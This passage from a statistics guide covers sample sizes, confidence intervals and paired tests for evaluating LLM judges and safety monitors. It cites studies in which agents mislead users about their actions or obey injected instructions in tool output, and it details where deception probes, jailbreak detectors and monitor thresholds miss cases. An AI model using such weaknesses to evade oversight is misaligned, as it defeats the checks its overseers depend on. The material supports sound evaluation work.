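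(s + z²/2n ± z √(s(1 − s)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The exact interval, which Clopper and Pearson introduced in 1934, uses binomial probabilities instead of the bell curve. It rules out an accuracy only if a judge with that accuracy would have less than a 2.5% chance of scoring at least as high as the observed score, or less than a 2.5% chance of scoring at least as low.

A Bayesian interval is the middle 95% of the distribution you get by treating every accuracy from 0% to 100% as equally likely, then updating on the judge's results. A bootstrap interval is the middle 95% of the judge's scores on thousands of new sets of 20 items, each drawn at random from the original 20 with repeats allowed.

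| Interval | 19 right out of 20 | 20 right out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | 85.4% to 104.6% | 100% to 100% |
| Bootstrap | 85% to 100% | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson | 76.4% to 99.1% | 83.9% to 100% |
| Bayesian | 76.2% to 98.8% | 83.9% to 99.9% |
| Exact | 75.1% to 99.9% | 83.2% to 100% |

The lower end of the Wald interval for 19 out of 20 is more misleading than its impossible upper end, which is easy to spot. The interval excludes a true accuracy of 80%, while the Wilson, Bayesian and exact intervals all include it.

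Wald, Wilson and exact 95% intervals are all meant to contain the true accuracy 95% of the time. With 20 items and a true accuracy of 95%, the Wald interval does so 64% of the time, the Wilson interval 92% and the exact interval 98%. Each figure is the sum of the probabilities of all the scores whose interval contains the true accuracy.

### How often the intervals contain the truth

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) ran this check in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, using 100 true accuracies drawn at random between 0% and 100%. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies using the bell curve for averages.) For each accuracy, they simulated 200 tests at each of four lengths: 3, 10, 30 and 100 items. They then measured each kind of interval's coverage, which is how often it contained the true accuracy.

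At 100 items, the 95% Wald intervals contained the true value 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals also fell short of the intended coverage, and both methods did worse on smaller sets. Wilson and Bayesian intervals stayed close to the intended coverage at every size, while exact intervals were wider than necessary. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals. They decline to name a size above which the Wald interval is safe, because the better methods are just as easy to use and do no worse on large sets.

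The 92.5% coverage is an average over all accuracies. The Wald interval does worst near 0% and 100%, and good judges have accuracies near 100%. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) gave accuracies near these extremes more weight. The simulations used sets of 15 to 100 items and twelve true accuracies from 2% to 98%, seven of which were at most 10% or at least 90%. Arawjo also drew small sets from the results of real AI models on large benchmarks and treated the score on the whole benchmark as the true accuracy.

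| Interval | Simulated, 15 items | Simulated, 50 items | Simulated, 100 items | Real results, 15 items | Real results, 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 69.1% | 87.5% | 91.3% | 84.9% | 94.9% |
| Bootstrap | 69.4% | 87.8% | 91.4% | 85.5% | 95.3% |
| Wilson | 95.6% | 95.2% | 94.6% | 96.1% | 96.2% |
| Bayesian | 96.7% | 95.2% | 94.7% | 96.2% | 96.2% |

Exact intervals averaged 97.6% coverage in the simulations and were about 10% wider than Wilson intervals. Arawjo recommends Wilson intervals for right-or-wrong verdicts and strongly advises against bootstrap intervals for fewer than 100 items.

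The bootstrap has the same flaw as the Wald interval. If the judge made no mistakes on the original items, no resampled set can contain one. Miller had already called bootstrapping unnecessary for simple averages over many questions, because the ordinary formula gives the same answer. Arawjo's objection is stronger, but in the real results the bootstrap's coverage was about right by 100 items. The objection matters most for tests of a few dozen items and for judges that are almost always right.

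### Comparing two judges

Suppose judge A has a true accuracy of 85% and judge B has one of 88%, and a team wants to know which is better. If each judge gets its own separate set of items, the variances of the two scores add. Miller gives the standard error of the difference as √(SE_A² + SE_B²), where SE_A and SE_B are the standard errors of the two scores. For a two-sided 5% test with 80% power, the number of items per judge is

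n = 7.85 × (0.85 × 0.15 + 0.88 × 0.12) / 0.03² ≈ 2,030

That makes about 4,060 items to label for a difference of 3 points.

A paired comparison is much cheaper. Both judges see the same items, and each item has a difference of 1 if only B is right, −1 if only A is right and 0 if they are both right or both wrong. Let d be the share of items on which exactly one judge is right, and δ the difference in accuracy. The squared difference is 1 on a share d of the items and 0 on the rest, so its average is d. Subtracting the square of the average difference gives the variance, d − δ². If d is 10%, the number of shared items is

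n = 7.85 × (0.10 − 0.03²) / 0.03² ≈ 860

The saving depends on how similar the judges' mistakes are.

| Share of items on which exactly one judge is right | Shared items needed to detect 85% against 88% |
|---|---|
| 5% | 430 |
| 10% | 860 |
| 15% | 1,300 |
| 23.4% (unrelated mistakes) | 2,030 |

In the last row, whether A gets an item wrong is unrelated to whether B does. Each judge then has to read as many items as it would with separate sets, although the team still needs only one set of gold labels. Comparisons usually need fewer items than this because judges tend to get the same items wrong.

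Readers who have only a report's summary figures can still calculate the paired standard error if the report gives each judge's standard error and the correlation r between the two judges' per-item scores. Miller's formula is √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B). In the example with 10% disagreement, r is about 0.58. Miller recommends reporting this correlation along with the difference and its paired standard error.

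The same reasoning applies to judges that give scores, such as 1 to 10, except that the variance of the per-item score differences replaces d − δ². In Miller's example, the scores run from 0 to 1, the differences have a variance of 1/9, and detecting a gap of 0.03 takes 969 questions. Miller concludes that new evaluations should have at least 1,000 questions.

Turning the formula round gives the smallest difference that a test of fixed size can reliably detect:

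δ ≈ 2.8 × √(d/n)

With 100 shared items and 10% disagreement, this is about 9 points. The judges would differ on about ten items, and B would have to be right on nearly all of them.

### McNemar's test

The statistician Quinn McNemar published the standard test for paired right-or-wrong results in 1947. It uses only the items on which exactly one judge is right. If the judges are equally accurate, each of these items is equally likely to favour either one, like a fair coin flip. If only A is right on a items and only B is right on b items, the test compares (b − a)/√(b + a) with the bell curve.

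In the example with 860 items, a typical result would be 56 items on which only B is right and 30 on which only A is right. The statistic is 26/√86 = 2.8, which gives a two-sided p-value of 0.5%. The 95% intervals would be about 82.6% to 87.4% for A's accuracy and 85.8% to 90.2% for B's. Because these overlap, a reader who compared them by eye might wrongly conclude that the test had found no difference. Overlap is a poor guide even when the judges are tested on separate sets of items. Arawjo notes in a post that two 95% intervals that just touch correspond to a p-value of about 0.6%, well below the usual 5% threshold.

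Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) use McNemar's test in *When LLMs get significantly worse* to check whether a compressed language model is less accurate than the original. A team that moves its judge to a cheaper, compressed version faces the same question. The test is paired, meaning that it compares both models on the same items. For models with about 50% accuracy that differ in correctness on 10% of items, the researchers calculate that ignoring the pairing overstates the standard error by a factor of about 2.2. With pairing and enough items, they could attribute drops in accuracy as small as 0.3% to real degradation.

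They also show that removing the items both models get right or both get wrong doesn't change the strength of the evidence. They recommend leaving out items that are unlikely to separate the models. Doing so cut one large benchmark almost in half while keeping most of the items that only one model got right. But the shortened set no longer measures either model's overall accuracy.

If judges A and B choose between only two verdicts, comparing them can take much less human labeling. When they give the same verdict on an item, they are both right or both wrong, whatever the gold label is. A team can therefore run both judges on 860 items and pay people to label only the 86 or so on which the verdicts differ. Those labels are enough to estimate the difference in accuracy, but not the accuracy of either judge.

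Different versions of McNemar's test can lead to different conclusions on small sets. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, give an example with 161 cancer patients. Of these, 16 had a complete response only after an extra round of treatment and 6 had one only before it. The bell-curve version of the test gives a p-value of 3.3%. The exact version, which adds up binomial probabilities, gives 5.3%, just above the 5% threshold.

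The exact version is too strict because, as with the 15 items, the counts are whole numbers, so the test can't have a false-positive rate of exactly 5% and has to stay below it. Across 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs, its false-positive rate averaged 2.0%. Fagerland and colleagues recommend a compromise called the mid-p test, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the two-sided exact p-value. In the cancer example, this gives a p-value of 3.5%. The mid-p test's false-positive rate didn't exceed 5% in any of the scenarios. Detecting a 25-point difference with 80% power took an average of 49 pairs with the exact test and 43 with the mid-p test. Arawjo also recommends the mid-p test for small sets of right-or-wrong verdicts.

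### Where the simulations disagree

Arawjo agrees with Bowyer and colleagues about intervals for a single judge, but not about intervals for the difference between two judges on the same items. Bowyer and colleagues found that on small paired sets, intervals from the non-Bayesian methods they tried contained the true difference far too rarely. They recommend a Bayesian method that models the correlation between the two judges' results.

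Arawjo tested fourteen methods and preferred a simple one by the statisticians Bonett and Price. It adds two imaginary items, one that only judge A gets right and one that only judge B gets right, then applies the usual paired formula. If two judges never differ on 100 items, the usual formula alone gives an interval of exactly zero for the difference between them, while Bonett and Price's method gives −2.7 to 2.7 points.

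In Arawjo's simulations, the worst coverage in any scenario was 91.7% for Bonett and Price's method and 89.0% for the Bayesian one. The Bayesian method had slightly more power, detecting 24% of real differences compared with 20% for Bonett and Price's. Both gaps are small, and either method is far better than the bootstrap. The bootstrap's coverage on simulated pairs was 63% at 15 items and 89% at 100, though on pairs from real benchmarks it again reached about 95% by 100 items. Arawjo also reports that the Bayesian method gets worse above about 125 items, which favours Bonett and Price's for a team that wants one method for all test sizes.

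The Bayesian approach can also give the probability that one judge is better, an advantage that coverage doesn't measure. Suppose one judge gets 19 out of 20 and another gets 17 out of 20 on a separate set. If every accuracy was equally likely beforehand, there is an 83% chance that the first judge is more accurate. A team that has to choose between them today may find that more useful than a p-value. But the figure depends on the starting assumption, and a team with good reason to think the judges were nearly equal should be less confident.

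### Showing that two judges are equally good

A team that wants to replace an expensive judge with a cheap one hopes to find no difference between them. A non-significant result is not enough to show this, as with the forecasting bots and the professionals, so the team has to choose a margin m in advance, such as 2 points.

The usual method is a pair of one-sided tests. One tests whether B is worse than A by m or more, and the other tests whether B is better than A by m or more. If both tests reject at the 5% level, the judges are equivalent within the margin. This is the same as checking that the 90% interval for the difference lies entirely between −m and m. If the judges really are equally accurate, the number of shared items for 80% power is

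n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × d / m² = 8.56 × d / m²

The 1.282 replaces the earlier 0.842 because the result can now fall too far in either direction, so the 20% chance of failure is split into 10% for each direction.

A team may only want to rule out that the cheap judge is much worse. This calls for a non-inferiority test, which has a factor of 6.18 instead of 8.56. The table uses a margin of 2 points and assumes that one judge is right and the other is wrong on 10% of items.

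| Aim | Shared items needed |
|---|---|
| Detect a real difference of 2 points (two-sided) | 1,950 |
| Show that B is less than 2 points worse, if they are equal | 1,550 |
| Show that they are within 2 points, if they are equal | 2,140 |
| Show that they are within 2 points, if they really differ by 1 | 6,200 |

The number in the last row is so large because the true difference is only 1 point from the edge of the margin. A margin of 1 point would take about 8,560 items even if the judges were exactly equal.

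*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) applies this method to claims that compressed models are as good as the originals. None of 16 published claims stated a margin in advance. Singh also collected 1,707 comparisons between a compressed model and its original. The two models had exactly the same accuracy in 145 of these, but in 128 of those 145 they got different items right. Two judges with equal accuracy may likewise approve different answers.

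In another of Singh's examples, two compressed versions of one model scored within 0.6 points of each other on 1,000 school maths problems, but on 17.7% of the problems one version was right and the other wrong. By the formula above, it would take about 3,780 problems to show that their scores are within 2 points of each other. Singh gives 2,730 because the calculation uses 0.842, whereas a claim that limits the difference in both directions needs 1.282. With 2,730 problems, the power is about 60% rather than 80%.

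Two results can differ significantly and still pass an equivalence test. *NOLLI* (2026) compares how well AI models solve puzzles in English and Korean. On 900 matched pairs of puzzles per model, McNemar's test found a significant difference between the languages for four of the twelve models. All twelve passed an equivalence test with a margin of 10 points, and none of the four differences was larger than 4.8 points. Equivalence depends on the margin, and 10 points is generous, because it would treat judges with accuracies of 80% and 71% as equal.

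Researchers can avoid arguments about the margin by reporting the smallest one that the data support. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does this in tests of whether language models can report on their own internal computation. The smallest margin is the size of the observed difference plus 1.645 standard errors. If two judges disagree on 10% of 860 shared items and differ by 0.5 points, the standard error is 1.08 points and the smallest margin is about 2.3 points. A reader can then treat the judges as equal if a difference of 3 points is acceptable, but not if they must be within 1 point of each other.

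### Comparing a judge with people

When items have no settled answer, a team can test whether the judge is as good as a typical human annotator. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) describes a non-inferiority test for this, which needs at least three human labels on each item but no gold label. The test picks three people's labels for each item and measures how well they agree, on a scale where 1 is full agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. It then replaces one of the three labels with the AI judge's and measures agreement again.

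The margin depends on how much people disagree. By default, it is a tenth of their disagreement. If the human labels have an agreement of 0.6, disagreement is 0.4 and the margin is 0.04, so agreement with the judge included must stay above 0.56. The test repeats the comparison on many resampled sets of items, and the judge passes if it stays within the margin in at least 95% of them.

Omar and colleagues tried 18 AI models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With a standard prompt, the models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. With the best of five prompting techniques for each combination, they passed in 95, though some of the increase may be due to luck because only the best result was counted.

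About 100 items were often enough, far fewer than the 1,550 in the table above. One reason is that many of the passing models agreed with people better than people agreed with one another, so their results were well inside the margin. The figure of 100 also applies to models that passed with 300 items, and a model close to the margin would need more.

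## How many items does a monitor for rare events need?

Only the bad cases in a test count toward a monitor's hit rate, and only the harmless ones count toward its false-alarm rate. The formulas for accuracy still work for each rate if n is the number of cases of the relevant kind, so the total size of the test is a poor guide to how precisely it measures either one.

Suppose a monitor catches 18 of 20 bad cases. The Wilson interval for its hit rate runs from 70% to 97%, whether the test also has 80 harmless cases or 80,000. The table compares two tests of 1,000 items. In both, the monitor catches 90% of the bad cases and flags about 1% of the harmless ones.

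| Test | 95% interval for the hit rate | 95% interval for the false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 bad, 980 harmless | 70% to 97% | 0.6% to 1.9% |
| 500 bad, 500 harmless | 87% to 92% | 0.4% to 2.3% |

Measuring a hit rate of 90% to within 5 points takes about 140 bad cases. If one case in 10,000 is bad, testers would have to draw about 1.4 million cases at random to find that many.

### The rule of three

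A careful monitor may raise no false alarms during a test, but its true false-alarm rate could still be above zero. The number of harmless cases in the test determines how high that rate could plausibly be.

If the true rate is F, the chance of no false alarms in n harmless cases is (1 − F)ⁿ. A rate is implausible if this chance is below 5%. The largest plausible rate therefore satisfies (1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05, or n × ln(1 − F) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When F is small, ln(1 − F) is close to −F, so

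F ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who want to know how common a complication could be when none of their patients has had it yet. The paper gives the rule for samples of more than 30.

No false alarms in 300 harmless cases therefore rules out only false-alarm rates above about 1%. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 harmless cases without a false alarm. The rule gives a one-sided limit. The upper limit of a two-sided exact interval is higher, at about 3.7/n, or 1.2% for 300 cases.

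Each false alarm raises the number of harmless cases needed. The upper limit on the false-alarm rate is about 4.7/n after one false alarm in n harmless cases and 7.8/n after three, so a team that sees one false alarm needs about 4,700 cases to rule out a rate of 0.1%. A monitor that is good enough can still easily fail a test that allows no false alarms in 3,000 harmless cases. Its chance of passing is only 22% if its true rate is 0.05%, and 74% if its true rate is 0.01%.

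The rule also works for hit rates. A monitor that catches all of 60 bad cases probably has a hit rate above 95%.

### How many alarms are real

A false-alarm rate of 1% sounds low, but harmless cases can outnumber bad ones by thousands to one. Let π be the base rate (the share of all cases that are bad), H the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate. By Bayes' theorem, the share of alarms that are real is

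πH / (πH + (1 − π)F)

If one in 10,000 cases is bad, a million cases include 100 bad ones, and a monitor with a 90% hit rate catches 90 of them. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it also flags about 1,000 harmless cases, so 90 of its roughly 1,090 alarms are real.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms per million cases | Share of alarms that are real | Harmless cases needed to rule out a higher rate, with no false alarms |
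|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.9% | 300 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 8% | 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 47% | 30,000 |
| 0.001% | 10 | 90% | 300,000 |

At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, catching every bad case instead of 90% of them would raise the share of alarms that are real only from 8% to 9%.

Intrusion detection in computer security has the same problem. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagines a small computer network that writes a million log records a day, of which 20 come from intruders. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. If it caught only 70% of intrusions at that false-alarm rate, 58% of its alarms would still be real. Axelsson also cites studies of power station and factory operators, which suggest that most stop trusting an alarm well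 before half of its warnings are false.

The same formula can be written as a ratio:

real alarms / false alarms = π/(1 − π) × H/F

At any base rate, the monitor with the highest H/F is the one for which the highest proportion of alarms are real, because the base rate affects every monitor equally. *HALLMARK* (2026) tests AI models that check whether the references in a paper are genuine. At an assumed base rate of 2%, only 4.0% of GPT-5.1's flags would be real, compared with 9.3% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's. These shares imply that H/F is about 2 for GPT-5.1 and 5 for Gemini. Gemini is the better choice for someone who has to check every flag, but it catches fewer of the bad references, so it may not be the better choice for someone who needs to catch every fake.

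The base rate is often a guess. *HALLMARK* cites a count of 53 papers with at least one bad reference among 4,841 at one conference, but the calculation needs the share of references that are bad, which is much lower. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether monitors can predict unethical actions before an agent takes them, assumes that 8% of cases are bad. That figure is a rate of malicious user requests, which the researchers use as the closest available proxy for misbehaviour by models.

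*PreAct-Bench* counts a monitor as informative if it misses at most 25% of bad cases and at least 70% of its flags are correct. None of the monitors it tested met both conditions. At a base rate of 8%, a monitor that catches 75% of bad cases would need a false-alarm rate of 2.8% or less. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the limit would be about 0.003%, and confirming that a monitor meets it would take around 90,000 harmless cases.

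### The ROC curve

Most monitors produce a suspicion score, and their operators flag cases that score above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more bad cases but also raises more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold.

*The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic* (Hanley and McNeil, 1982) uses an example from radiology. One reader rated 109 brain scans, 51 abnormal and 58 normal, on a scale from 1 (definitely normal) to 5 (definitely abnormal).

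| Scans flagged | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Rated 5 | 65% | 3% |
| Rated 4 or 5 | 86% | 22% |
| Rated 3 to 5 | 90% | 33% |
| Rated 2 to 5 | 94% | 43% |

The ROC curve joins these points with straight lines, running from the corner where the reader flags nothing to the corner where the reader flags everything. The area under it, the AUC, can also be computed by pairing each abnormal scan with each normal one and finding how often the reader ranked the abnormal scan higher. Ties count as half. The 51 abnormal and 58 normal scans make 2,958 pairs. The reader ranked the abnormal scan higher in 2,487 of them and tied on 310, so the AUC is (2,487 + 155) / 2,958 = 0.893.

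The AUC doesn't depend on the share of bad cases, so a test that is half bad cases can measure it fairly. For the same reason, a high AUC doesn't show that most alarms will be real.

### How precise is an AUC?

Fifty bad and fifty harmless cases make 2,500 pairs, but the pairs are not independent. Each case appears in 50 of them, so one badly scored case can put all 50 in the wrong order. The standard error of an AUC of 0.90 is therefore larger than the 0.006 it would be with 2,500 independent items.

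Hanley and McNeil's formula accounts for this. With b bad cases, m harmless cases and an AUC of A, the standard error is

√( [A(1 − A) + (b − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (m − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (b × m) )

Q₁ is the chance that two random bad cases both score higher than one random harmless case. Q₂ is the chance that one random bad case scores higher than two random harmless ones. Testers can calculate both from their data. Before a test, they can use approximations that Hanley and McNeil found slightly cautious for AUCs of 0.8 or more:

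Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A)

For A = 0.90, Q₁ is 0.818, Q₂ is 0.853 and A² is 0.81. With 50 cases of each kind, the top of the fraction is

0.09 + 49 × 0.0082 + 49 × 0.0426 = 2.58

Dividing by 2,500 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.032, so the 95% interval is about 0.90 plus or minus 0.06. Quadrupling the number of cases of each kind would halve the interval's width. For AUCs very close to 1, Hanley and McNeil recommend an asymmetric interval.

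A larger test can be less precise if it has few bad cases. With 10 bad and 990 harmless cases, the same formula gives an interval of plus or minus 0.13, twice as wide as with 50 of each, despite ten times as many items. Adding any number of harmless cases would leave it at 0.13, because almost all the uncertainty comes from the 10 bad ones.

*Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026) shows the same problem with the classes reversed. It tests methods for detecting false answers from two small language models, using 200 trivia questions for each. One model got only 12 questions right and the other got 5, so there were very few correct answers to tell apart from the false ones. The intervals for the AUC were between 0.13 and 0.36 wide. On the model with 12 correct answers, the methods' AUCs ranged from 0.691 to 0.836, but the test couldn't establish which method was best.

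Comparing two monitors takes many more cases. Hanley and McNeil calculate that detecting a difference between AUCs of 0.825 and 0.90 takes 176 bad and 176 harmless cases per monitor, for a one-sided 5% test with 80% power. Detecting a difference between 0.90 and 0.925 takes 960 of each.

These numbers are for monitors tested on separate sets of cases. A paired comparison, which tests both monitors on the same cases, usually needs fewer. Hanley and McNeil's follow-up, *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983), adjusts for the correlation between two AUCs from the same cases but assumes the scores follow bell curves.

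The usual method today, which DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson published in 1988, doesn't need that assumption. For each bad case, it finds the share of harmless cases with lower scores, and for each harmless case, the share of bad cases with higher scores. The spread of these shares gives the standard error of an AUC. To compare two monitors, the method uses the difference between their shares on each case. The *roctab* command in Stata, a widely used statistics program, calculates standard errors this way by default.

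### Why the hit rate at a low false-alarm rate is so noisy

A monitor in use has one threshold, so it should be judged by its hit rate at a false-alarm rate that people can tolerate. McNeil and Hanley (1984) treat this hit rate as a separate measure and show how to calculate confidence limits for it. The hit rate is far less stable than the AUC, because the AUC uses the ranking of every case, while the hit rate at a low false-alarm rate depends heavily on the few harmless cases with the highest scores.

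Suppose testers have 100 harmless cases and want a false-alarm rate of 1%. They set the threshold at the second-highest score, so exactly one case scores above it. Another 100 cases would give a different threshold. In 95% of such samples, the true false-alarm rate at the chosen threshold would be between 0.24% and 5.5%. With 1,000 harmless cases and ten above the threshold, the range would be about 0.55% to 1.8%.

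Suppose the scores of harmless and bad cases follow two bell curves of equal width, and the AUC is 0.95. The hit rate is then 50% at a false-alarm rate of exactly 1%, 31% at 0.24%, and 77% at 5.5%. Which 100 harmless cases are chosen can therefore change the hit rate by more than 40 points, even with an unlimited supply of bad cases. The same choice changes the AUC by only about 0.02 in either direction.

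Results for real monitors can vary more than this. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) tests detectors for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. For one kind of jailbreak against Llama-2, the hit rate rose from 11.4% to 100% as the false-alarm rate went from 5.4% to 7.6%, a difference of about two false alarms per 100 harmless prompts. The detectors compare each prompt with a set of reference prompts. For the same kind of jailbreak against a Mistral model, the hit rate ranged from 0% to 100% depending on which reference prompts the researchers drew, while the overall AUC stayed fairly stable.

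A probe with a high AUC can also have a good hit rate at a strict threshold. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reproduces a deception probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). The probe had an AUC of 0.963 and a hit rate of 86.7% at a 1% false-alarm rate. If the scores for honest and deceptive text followed bell curves of equal width, the same AUC would give a hit rate of only 58% at that false-alarm rate. Testers therefore have to measure the hit rate at the threshold they plan to use.

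### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

Testers can also choose a threshold whose false-alarm rate is unlikely to exceed a given limit, F. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) does this using the reasoning behind the rule of three. If testers set the threshold at the highest score among n independent harmless cases, the chance that its true false-alarm rate exceeds F is (1 − F)ⁿ. For 95% confidence that the rate is at most 5%, they need 59 harmless cases. At the same confidence, a limit of 10% requires 29 cases and a limit of 0.1% requires 2,995.

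With so few cases, the threshold needed for the guarantee is usually stricter than it has to be, so the monitor misses bad cases that a lower threshold would catch. When the threshold is set at the highest of 59 scores, the false-alarm rate averages 1.7%, well under the 5% allowed. In one of Gao's datasets, 372 harmless cases were enough to set the threshold at the twelfth-highest score, where the rate averages 3.2%.

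In another of Gao's tests, a monitor had to predict whether an agent working in a web browser would fail its task. Only 23 independent harmless cases were available for setting the threshold, too few to guarantee that the false-alarm rate would stay within even 10%, so the monitor raised no alarms and caught none of the failures.

### Two monitors with 37 and 38 bad cases

Gao's main example uses AgentDojo, a set of tasks in which an attacker plants text in a tool's output to make an agent follow the attacker's instructions. The monitor uses the agent's activations to predict whether the agent will comply. The test had 1,190 planned runs, with ten attempts at each task, but yielded only 82 usable cases. Of these, 38 included an attempt where the agent complied, 75 included one where it didn't, and 31 included both.

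One version of the monitor had an AUC of 0.922 on individual attempts, but it caught none of the 38 bad cases at the threshold meant for a 5% false-alarm rate. By the rule of three, even 38 cases are enough to rule out a hit rate above about 8% at that threshold. Telling a hit rate of 85% from one of 90% would have taken far more bad cases.

The thresholds also failed to keep false alarms at the intended level. At the setting meant for 10%, two other versions of the monitor flagged 14 and 15 of the 75 harmless cases, or 18.7% and 20%. Gao calculates that 14 or more would happen by chance less than 0.2% of the time, even allowing for uncertainty in the threshold. It is more likely that the test cases differed from the 100 harmless cases used to set the threshold. Setting it with more cases of the same kind wouldn't have prevented this, because the false-alarm guarantee applies only to new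 cases from the same source.

Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDecept*, report a monitor with an even higher AUC. They gave agents everyday tasks such as returning a purchase, and an AI judge decided whether each agent had misled the user about what it had done. They then tested a probe for detecting false claims on 332 runs by Google's Gemini models, 37 of which contained one. Its AUC was 0.979, with a standard error of about 0.017 by Hanley and McNeil's formula.

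The researchers set the thresholds using single neutral turns (a turn is one step of a run) but counted hits over whole runs, which averaged 16 turns in the benchmark. The last column shows how often a harmless 16-turn run would set off at least one false alarm if the turns were independent.

| False-alarm rate per turn | Deceptive runs caught | 95% interval for the hit rate | False-alarm rate per run |
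|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7 of 37 | 9% to 34% | 15% |
| 2% | 21 of 37 | 41% to 71% | 28% |
| 5% | 37 of 37 | 91% to 100% | 56% |

The perfect hit rate in the last row may therefore come with false alarms on more than half of all harmless runs. The true figure is probably lower, because turns in the same run tend to be similar, but it could still be many times the 5% in the first column. The intervals are also too narrow, because they leave out the uncertainty from the harmless turns used to set each threshold.

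Zhang and colleagues also tested a combined detector for false claims, concealment and evasive wording. The test included 39 bad runs, only two more than the test of the probe for false claims. The combined detector's 36% hit rate at the 2% setting therefore reflects almost entirely how well it detects false claims, and the test has too few other cases to measure how well it detects concealment.

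### Adding bad cases to a test

Random samples contain so few bad cases that testers usually add more, creating an enriched test set. This is the only practical way to measure most hit rates, but the share of alarms that are real in an enriched test is meaningless until testers reweight it to the real base rate. If a monitor has a 90% hit rate and a 1% false-alarm rate, 99% of its alarms will be real when half the cases are bad, but only 0.9% will be real when one case in 10,000 is bad.

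To reweight, testers measure the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F separately, then put them and the real base rate into the formula for the share of alarms that are real. Most of the uncertainty comes from F. Suppose a monitor catches 18 of 20 bad cases and flags 3 of 3,000 harmless ones. At a base rate of one in 10,000, an estimated 8% of alarms are real. Varying the hit rate across its interval, 70% to 97%, would move that share only between about 6.5% and 9%. Varying the false-alarm rate across its interval, 0.03% to 0.29%, would move it between 3% and 21%.

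Harmless cases may need reweighting too, because testers often include difficult ones that resemble bad cases. Suppose a monitor for cyberattacks flags 10% of legitimate security questions, which make up 1% of traffic, and 0.01% of everything else. Its overall false-alarm rate is 0.01 × 10% + 0.99 × 0.01%, or about 0.11%. The measured rate would be 10% on a test of only security questions and 0.01% on a test with none.

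A team with a monitor already in use can label a random sample of its alarms to measure the share that are real. Two hundred labels would be enough to measure a share of 8% to within about 4 points. But labeling alarms doesn't show how many bad cases the monitor missed. Suppose it has raised 90 real alarms in a million cases, and the team checks 3,000 unflagged cases without finding a bad one. By the rule of three, up to 0.1% of the unflagged cases could still be bad, or about 1,000 cases. The hit rate could then be as low as 8%, or 90 of about 1,090 bad cases.

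The team can improve on this by checking more of the unflagged cases with high suspicion scores, where misses are most likely. It then has to weight each checked case by the inverse of its chance of selection. If the team checks one in 10 high-scoring cases and one in 1,000 of the rest, each miss it finds counts as 10 in the first group and 1,000 in the second, so a single miss in the second group would change the estimate a great deal.

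### Synthetic bad cases

When real bad cases are scarce, testers often write synthetic ones or have an AI model generate them. This can supply thousands of cases, but the confidence interval then describes the monitor's hit rate on synthetic cases. If real bad cases look different, the interval can be narrow and still exclude the monitor's hit rate on real ones.

In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on more than a million chunks of agents' work, much of it produced by an automated system that tries to get an agent to misbehave. A separate language model divided the conversations into chunks and labelled them. In the test, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks, while a language model that read the text caught 72.7%. The researchers set the probe's threshold to flag at most 5% of harmless validation conversations.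 If it flagged 5% of harmless cases in real traffic, and one case in 10,000 was harmful, only about 0.2% of its alarms would be real. The false-alarm rate on real traffic may well be lower, because the harmless conversations were chosen to be challenging, but the test can't show by how much.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) addresses part of this problem by testing on several kinds of data. It uses four sets of harmless prompts, including long samples of random traffic, and five sets of attacks, including long prompts, conversations with several turns and attacks generated by an automated system. All the test sets differ from the data used to train the probes and set their thresholds. Probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, and testing on more short prompts would not have revealed this weakness.

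Testing each kind of attack separately requires enough attacks of each kind. If the hit rate is 90%, measuring it to within 5 points on each of the five sets would take about 700 attacks, or 140 per set. Spreading 140 attacks evenly across all five sets would leave 28 per set and intervals of roughly 11 points either side.

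## How many items does a claim about calibration need?

Every item helps measure a judge's accuracy, but a claim about calibration has to hold at every level of stated probability. Only answers rated near 70% help check the 70% ratings, so if the ratings are spread evenly over ten bins, a 1,000-item test has about 100 items in each bin.

The table is for a calibrated judge whose probabilities are spread evenly from 0% to 100%.

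| What the test must establish | Items needed |
|---|---|
| The average probability is within 5 points of the overall share of good answers | 260 |
| The same within 10 points, in each of ten bins | 950 |
| The same within 5 points, in each of ten bins | 3,790 |

These numbers come from the formula for measuring accuracy. The first row is for the whole test, and the other two are for the middle bins, which need the most items. Each bin has its own 95% interval, so with ten bins there is about a 40% chance that at least one interval misses the true value.

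### Computing the ECE

The expected calibration error (ECE) combines the gaps in all the bins into one number. Suppose a judge rates 40 answers:

| Stated probability | Answers | Good answers | Observed frequency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 | 1 | 10% | 10 points |
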